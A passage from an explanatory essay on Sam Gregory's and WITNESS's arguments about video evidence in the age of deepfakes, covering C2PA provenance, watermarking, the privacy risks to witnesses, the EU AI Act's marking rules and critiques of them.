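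He also wants to centre the voices and needs of people who face abuses. In Teresa's case, that means asking street vendors what they fear before designing an app for them. The vendors might care more about hiding a video when an officer demands their phone than about cryptographic signatures.

The remaining principle is to work with technologists and technology companies while also challenging them. Gregory explains in the thesis that most activists depend on commercial platforms to communicate and organise, so he doesn't simply tell them to leave. His best example of the approach is ObscuraCam, an app that WITNESS developed with Guardian Project to hide identities in phone images and video. WITNESS used the working app to argue that YouTube should offer something similar, and YouTube added a blurring tool, a decision that Gregory says WITNESS's research informed. An organisation that works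 closely with a company may, however, become reluctant to oppose it in public. C2PA is a harder test of the approach than the blurring tool, because WITNESS both helps to shape the standard and studies its possible harms.

### When better evidence raises the bar

Advice that helps one witness can make another look less credible. Suppose Teresa's neighbour also filmed the shooting, for six seconds, through a dirty window and without any special app. The more common careful filming and signed provenance become, the more suspicious the neighbour's clip looks without them, and a lawyer can ask why it has neither.

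Gregory acknowledges this in the thesis, where he writes that norms for gathering evidence can set "unhelpful and unrealistic professional boundaries". He also lists the "ratchet effect" of new infrastructure among the implications for human rights defenders. Just Security calls the resulting unfairness "epistemic injustice", in which people with the least power are often the least believed.

There is some evidence that courts haven't raised the bar this far. The TRUE researchers reviewed international and domestic case law and found relatively few suggestions that user-generated evidence (recordings people make on their own devices) was AI-generated. In one exception, Ukraine and the Netherlands relied on a photograph of a Russian soldier before the European Court of Human Rights. One of its two versions lacked the number on a tank. Russia pointed to this and to a faint halo around the soldier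 as signs of "potential fakery". The soldier had replaced his own profile picture with the edited version. In a November 2022 decision, the court held that Russia's hints fell well short of establishing fabrication.

That is encouraging for Teresa, because the court expected the party alleging fakery to support the allegation. But the review dates from 2024, before Sora 2, and most accusations of abuse never reach a court. Just Security also warns against stricter admissibility rules. It proposes that judges issue more flexible guidelines on the information that should accompany a recording, such as metadata and chain of custody (the record of who has held the file). Still, Teresa's neighbour has neither, and a busy judge could easily treat the guidelines as requirements.

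As an example from outside the courts, WITNESS points to Minneapolis, where videos by bystanders and independent observers contradicted official statements and forced political responses. Gregory called the case "clearly an affirmation that we can still show what's real with video". Ordinary footage can apparently still persuade people, at least in a city with many cameras and close press attention.

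This tension doesn't defeat Gregory's thesis, but it does limit how people should use his advice. Strong provenance can count in a video's favour, but people shouldn't hold a lack of it against a video. WITNESS also wants to move some of the work away from witnesses. In 2023, it called for "firm responsibility across the AI, tech, and information pipeline", and in 2026 it wrote that individual efforts alone were not enough.

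### The Rohingya archive and legal evidence

Hamilton and Okeowo (2025), in *Digital Evidence*, apply the idea of fortifying the truth to international law. Rebecca Hamilton is a law professor at American University, and Adebayo Okeowo works at WITNESS, Gregory's organization, so the article develops Gregory's position rather than testing it independently.

"Fortify the Truth" begins in 2011, when Syrians filmed atrocities that foreign reporters couldn't reach. Lawyers and investigators then developed protocols so that such footage could withstand scrutiny in court. The protocols were useful, but they also moved expertise and power from the communities that filmed the evidence to institutions in richer countries. Hamilton and Okeowo fear that tools for verifying media against AI fakes will do the same.

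"Fortify the Truth" uses the Rohingya Genocide Archive as its main example of a better method. In 2017, videos emerged of Myanmar's military burning villages and committing other crimes against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. Some were on social media, where platforms might remove them for being graphic, and others existed only on witnesses' phones. WITNESS worked with Rohingya Vision, an online news site, to set up the archive and trained Rohingya people to preserve, analyse and catalogue the footage themselves.

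Local knowledge made the catalogue more accurate. Alel Chaung and Aley Chaung, for instance, are separate village tracts, but an outsider could have taken the names for two spellings of one place. Other villages were hard to find on a digital map, even for archivists born there. The military had razed some of them and the government had begun building on the land, and Google Maps used official names that often differed from the Rohingya ones. The team eventually asked people who remembered where the villages had stood to go there and send back coordinates.

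This is good evidence for community control, since satellite images and software alone would have left gaps or introduced errors. It is weaker evidence about deepfakes, because the difficulty was establishing where real events had happened, and Hamilton and Okeowo don't report a case in which a court accepted the archive's material despite a claim that it was fake.

"Fortify the Truth" uses Nigeria to show that accurate footage may not be enough on its own. On 20 October 2020, security forces fired on people protesting against police violence at the Lekki Toll Gate in Lagos, and a musician known as DJ Switch streamed it live on Instagram. The army first denied being there and later admitted it. A year later, the information minister was still calling the event a "phantom massacre". Many activists felt vindicated only when CNN, a wealthy foreign broadcaster, corroborated their videos and linked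 bullet casings from the scene to ammunition that the Nigerian military commonly used.

Hamilton and Okeowo conclude that what satisfies a judge in The Hague shouldn't become the only standard of truth. They recommend asking each community what it needs, which they think is more often training in basic skills, such as reverse image search, than access to advanced technology. They add that some communities consider AI-generated visualisations counterproductive because these make audiences more sceptical. They cite only one interview for this, but the point is a useful warning about the "presentation opportunities" in Gregory's article.

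## Showing how media was made without exposing who made it

A provenance app could lead the police to Teresa. To avoid this, Gregory argues that viewers should be able to learn how a video was made, including anything AI added to it, without learning who made it. Whether this is possible depends on what the provenance record contains.

### What C2PA adds to a file

C2PA's standard attaches a signed record, called a manifest, to a photo, video or audio file. The public name for these records is Content Credentials, which IPTC, a standards body for news media, likens to a "nutrition label". LF Decentralized Trust (2025), part of the Linux Foundation, set out the components in a presentation. With them, Teresa's video might go through four stages:

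1. Her camera app saves the video and writes statements about it, called assertions, such as which device she used. One assertion ties the record to the exact contents of the file by means of a hash.
2. The app lists the assertions in a single claim and signs it with a cryptographic key. A digital certificate links the key to the app. If anyone later changes the video or the claim, the check fails.
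3. Teresa's niece trims the clip and blurs a bystander's face. Her editing program writes a new manifest that lists these actions, names the original as an "ingredient" and carries a new signature.
4. A website or inspection tool checks the signatures and shows viewers the history.

A viewer who relies on the record relies on whoever signed it. C2PA's technical specification allows the signer to be a device, a piece of software, or a person who is anonymous or uses a pseudonym, so Teresa's name doesn't have to appear. People who want to add their identity can use an extension from a separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG).

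The record can still reveal more than its maker intends. Its assertions may include a thumbnail of the original, which could show the face that the niece blurred. Paquin (2026) notes in *Privacy for C2PA signers* that C2PA allows assertions to be redacted, but the niece would have to know that the thumbnail was there.

Records are also easy to lose. A screenshot is a new file with no history, and many platforms discard metadata when someone uploads a video. Gregory wrote in his Sora piece that C2PA data is usually lost when content moves between platforms. The standard allows software to reconnect a file with its removed record, but only if a copy exists somewhere and the software can recognise the file.

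An invisible watermark is a faint pattern in the pixels or sound, so it may survive when the metadata doesn't. It usually carries much less information than metadata, often little more than which company's AI produced the file. Detection needs neither a watermark nor a manifest, but it gives only an estimate. Gregory complained to the US Senate in *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Gregory, 2023) that people use "watermarking" for visible labels, invisible patterns and signed metadata. He expected that a workable system would need signed metadata along with watermarks or other signals for AI content, and that journalists would still need detection for files with no provenance.

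None of these methods shows that the content is true. If Myanmar's military television station had signed the Yangon minister's confession with a C2PA camera, the record would have correctly shown that the recording was unaltered, even if someone had forced the minister to read those words. A genuine, signed video can also circulate under a false caption. In his Senate testimony, Gregory gave the example of a foreign state television channel that documents its files perfectly but is still unreliable, while viewers distrust a citizen journalist who can't safely use the same tools.

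### The dilemmas of 2019

Gregory and Gabriela Ivens described that unfairness in *Ticks or It Didn't Happen* (2019), before C2PA existed. A tick is the checkmark a platform might put beside a verified video. Gregory and Ivens conducted 21 interviews and set out fourteen dilemmas for the makers of provenance tools. WITNESS was one of those makers, having released InformaCam, the forerunner of ProofMode, with Guardian Project in 2013.

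The most serious danger was that provenance could expose the witness. Ivens and Gregory compared it to the nearly invisible yellow dots that many colour printers add to each page and that identify the printer. Such dots helped lead to the arrest of Reality Winner, an American suspected of leaking a document in 2017, and a signed video could lead to a witness in much the same way. Some developers had reduced the risk. Truepic chose not to record a device fingerprint and let users give only their city, or no location at all. Yemeni human rights advocates who used an app called Tella were so frightened of being located that they turned the metadata off, which was safer but removed much of the proof the app could provide.

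Other people couldn't use the tools at all. Most worked only in English, and they might not work on old phones or with poor GPS reception. One product, Amber Authenticate, was mainly for American police body cameras. A police officer at a protest could therefore record authenticated footage while a protester had only ordinary phone video.

Social media platforms could make both problems worse. Ivens and Gregory expected platforms to adopt their own authenticity measures, which would immediately make verification seem more necessary. Platforms would also decide how much to reveal about each video. Publishing location and device data could endanger the person who filmed it, but if the platform showed only a tick, viewers would have to trust a judgement they couldn't examine. Platforms that removed metadata from public copies often kept it themselves, and courts had asked for it.

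Finally, people might start to distrust any media without a verification tick. The developers said they didn't want this, but Ivens and Gregory pointed out that regulators or the public could turn an optional signal into a requirement. They wanted provenance to be one signal of trust among several. The World Privacy Forum, which reviewed C2PA independently, has since found that missing C2PA metadata can count against a file. This supports the 2019 warning, though it doesn't show how often viewers reject real videos for this reason.

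C2PA addressed some of these concerns more fully than others. The specification lets people sign anonymously or under a pseudonym. C2PA's *Harms Modelling* acknowledges that its assessment of possible harms drew on WITNESS's work and consultations. But Gregory co-chaired the taskforce responsible for that subject and co-wrote WITNESS's account of the process. WITNESS's influence on the specification is plausible, but most of the evidence for it comes from Gregory and his colleagues, and other members may have wanted anonymous signing anyway. A technical standard can't do much about exclusion and platform control, because C2PA can publish a format that works on a cheap phone but can't make a manufacturer install it or a platform preserve it.

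### "How" and "who"

By 2023, Gregory was asking lawmakers to protect the same distinction. In the Senate testimony, he called the mixture of AI and human work in a piece of media its "recipe". He argued that the public needs to know the recipe, and that this "should not require a correlation to the identity of 'who' made the content". He compared compulsory identification to social media rules that make people use their real names, which can endanger survivors of domestic violence. In his TED talk that year, he made the same case for citizen journalists under repressive governments and for satirists.

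Gregory proposes that the law could sometimes require disclosure that AI generated something, but that provenance for media made without AI tools should always be opt-in. He would keep personal data out of both by default. Under this proposal, Teresa would not break any rule by filming without an app.

Gregory also told the Senate that most audiovisual content already involves AI, which makes it hard to decide what a law should cover. If Teresa's phone automatically sharpens faces, a broad law could require it to attach a record that she never chose. A narrow law could miss a real video in which someone had used AI to add a gun. Gregory's recipe would at least distinguish sharpening from adding a gun, which a simple "made with AI" label can't do, but lawmakers would still have to decide which of them should trigger a legal duty.

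In July 2026, WITNESS tested C2PA against seven invented scenarios in *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*. Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt, quotes several of them in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026). In one, a documentary filmmaker uses C2PA software because her international distributors require it. She gives her name, email address and country when she installs it. By default, the software uses the CAWG identity extension to add her account details to every file she exports, and the option to turn this off is in an advanced menu she has never opened. She films managers confronting workers who are organising without official recognition, then sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom group, but the file contains her name.

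Gregory's rule would have protected her, because the software added identifying information that nobody needed. A fairly simple fix is for the software to leave identity off unless users turn it on, and to show them what a file contains before they export it. But C2PA also allows software to include identity by default. And although no law required her to use the software, her distributors did. Making it opt-in gives people little choice if they can't get work without opting in.

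Another of WITNESS's scenarios is harder for Gregory. A human rights organisation removes personal information from its footage of war crimes, but the file still shows which tool signed it. The organisation has used the same tool to publish material under its own name in places where its staff are safer. Because few others in the region use the tool, a hostile government can compare the records and work out who was filming.

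A record of how media was made can reveal who made it. A tool's signature is a legitimate part of that record, but it can identify people when only a handful use the tool. Dates, places and devices can also identify people over months of published work, even if each file looks harmless. Checking a file may expose the viewer too, because the checking software may contact an outside server, which can log the viewer's internet address and the time.

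Paquin describes ways of signing that would help with part of this problem. A photographer could prove that she works for a news agency without anyone, including the agency, being able to tell which photographer she is. This would protect her if a court ordered the agency to name her, but less well if the agency had only two photographers in the country. The scenarios are fictional, so they show how exposure could happen but not how often it does. However, the attack on the organisation needs only public records and a small group of users.

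### The Sora piece

Gregory's opinion piece on Sora appeared in late 2025, soon after OpenAI released Sora 2, and its tone was much more urgent. In part of it, he explains why ordinary viewers can't protect themselves by looking for mistakes. He had told the House of Representatives in *Advances in Deepfake Technology* (Gregory, 2023) that six-fingered hands and unblinking eyes were temporary flaws. Developers fix such flaws, so a viewer who has learned to look for them may be more willing to trust the next fake without them. In the Sora piece, he compares telling people to look for flaws to teaching them to spot forged banknotes by hand while the printers improve every day.

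Gregory wants companies to build watermarks that last and provenance data that people can read, since users could easily remove Sora's watermarks and had trouble finding its C2PA metadata. He also wants them to stop AI videos from crowding authentic material out of people's feeds. He wants lawmakers to require this investment and to strengthen protection against the use of people's faces and voices, while leaving room for parody.

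One of his examples suggests that this won't be enough. An AI-generated protester confessed to violence in a video, and people who shared it believed it despite its AI labels. A more durable watermark would help if they missed the labels, because a platform could use it to display a clearer warning, but it would do little if they saw the labels and didn't care.

The urgency is also a change from "Prepare, Don't Panic". In 2019, Ivens and Gregory warned against hurried solutions to a deepfake problem that didn't yet exist, and added, "don't over prepare, either." In September 2023, Gregory told the Senate that the time to act had come. Two months later, though, he told the House that most people still couldn't make convincing video of complex scenes. Sora 2 removed much of that reassurance. In the new piece, he wrote of a "fog of doubt settling over everything we see" and a ticking clock.

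Most of this change follows from the technology, since advice to build safeguards before fakes are common has to become more urgent once they are. But Gregory had argued for years that talk about the end of truth helps people who want to deny real evidence, and "fog of doubt" is close to that kind of talk. He says that society is "not there yet", but he doesn't consider whether his warning could make a real video easier to dismiss.

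### Marking becomes law

Gregory named two laws in the piece, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act and California's AB 853. Article 50 requires companies to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form, according to CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow. People who publish deepfakes must separately disclose them (Orrick, *EU AI Act*, 2026). These duties began on 2 August 2026 (Constantin, *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*, 2026), but companies had until December to comply for models already on the market (Ars Technica, *Claude's new Scarlet Letter watermark is invisible — for now*, 2026). Similar California rules took effect the same week. Gregory had praised California for requiring disclosure of AI-generated content and for giving people options to protect authentic content.

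Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI committed to the EU's code of practice, Slashdot reported. United Nations University notes that Google's SynthID watermark covers text, photos, audio and video, and that Anthropic marks the output of new Claude models worldwide. To watermark text, the model slightly favours certain words according to a secret key, and software with the key can detect the pattern in a long enough passage.

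Such marks have gaps. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that Claude's mark can appear on text that a person wrote and Claude only proofread, and can disappear when someone rewrites a passage heavily. A developer soon released a tool for removing the mark. Byrne's *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (2026) reported on 2 December that the public still lacked effective tools for checking text. Gregory had also warned in 2023 that small companies and open-source developers might be unable to build reliable invisible watermarks. A forger can choose a generator that leaves no mark, so the absence of a mark doesn't prove that a video of a massacre is real.

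### Masnick's objections

Masnick thinks the EU has regulated the wrong problem. In *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (Masnick, 2026), he argues that fear of deepfakes was overhyped, that people have correctly identified most AI-altered content, and that people who falsely dismiss real recordings of themselves as deepfakes usually fail. He expects the new marks to hurt people who use AI reasonably. For example, someone who translates her own essay with Claude may be accused of cheating because the mark shows only whether she used AI, not how.

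Masnick and Gregory are closer on that last point than they seem. Gregory told the Senate that marking AI content shouldn't be a punishment and that people shouldn't take a label to mean deception. He also considered visible watermarks inadequate because they can't show the recipe. The EU's code doesn't require marks on text that a model has only corrected or translated, as Masnick acknowledges, so Anthropic went further than it had to. A detailed record would treat the translator more fairly than a yes-or-no mark, but it could make the privacy problem worse because it would contain more information about her.

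They disagree more deeply about the size of the threat. Masnick gives no figures for his claim that people recognise most AI-altered content, and reviewers in the August 2026 test took 633 generated videos for real, which is evidence against it. His view that false denials usually fail has better support, since Schiff and colleagues found them largely ineffective against video. But he gives too little weight to sexual deepfakes. Gregory told the House of an estimate that more such videos would appear in 2023 than in all previous years combined. A watermark wouldn't help the women in these videos much, because the videos can humiliate them even when every viewer knows they are fake. Verfassungsblog's *The Problems with "General Purpose AI Detectability"* (2026) describes detecting synthetic content as "not one challenge but many", and sexual deepfakes are a good example.

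Masnick's later article, on the filmmaker, is less hostile to marking. He accepts that watermarks can be very useful but objects to lawmakers requiring provenance before they understand how it could expose people. Gregory had been making almost the same argument since 2019.

### A right to reality

After Gregory left WITNESS, two of his former colleagues, Castellanos and Santos, asked in a November 2026 essay whether people need a "right to reality". They argue that existing human rights mostly protect individuals, while the loss of a shared ability to establish facts harms everyone a little and may have no single victim or culprit. They think reinterpreting existing rights might be enough, and don't insist on a new one.

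They propose protecting five things: knowing how content was made, being believed, not being impersonated, not being deceived on a large scale, and having a say in how authenticity infrastructure is run. They keep Gregory's distinction between showing how media was made and exposing who made it. They would also ask companies and states to take reasonable steps, such as due diligence, but not to guarantee that watermarks or detectors always work, which is sensible because both fail easily.

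Being believed is the most difficult of the five. Castellanos and Santos say that nobody should dismiss authentic evidence as fake, but also that no government or company should have the power to define what is real. Someone has to decide that Teresa's video is authentic before she can claim that the police wrongly dismissed it. If the police decide, the right is useless to her, and if a court does, she may have to produce the proof that Castellanos and Santos want to spare her. It might work better to impose a narrower duty on officials who call a video fake, requiring them to give evidence. The European Court of Human Rights came close to this when it rejected Russia's hints about the soldier's photograph, and Teresa could benefit from such a rule without signing her video or giving her name.
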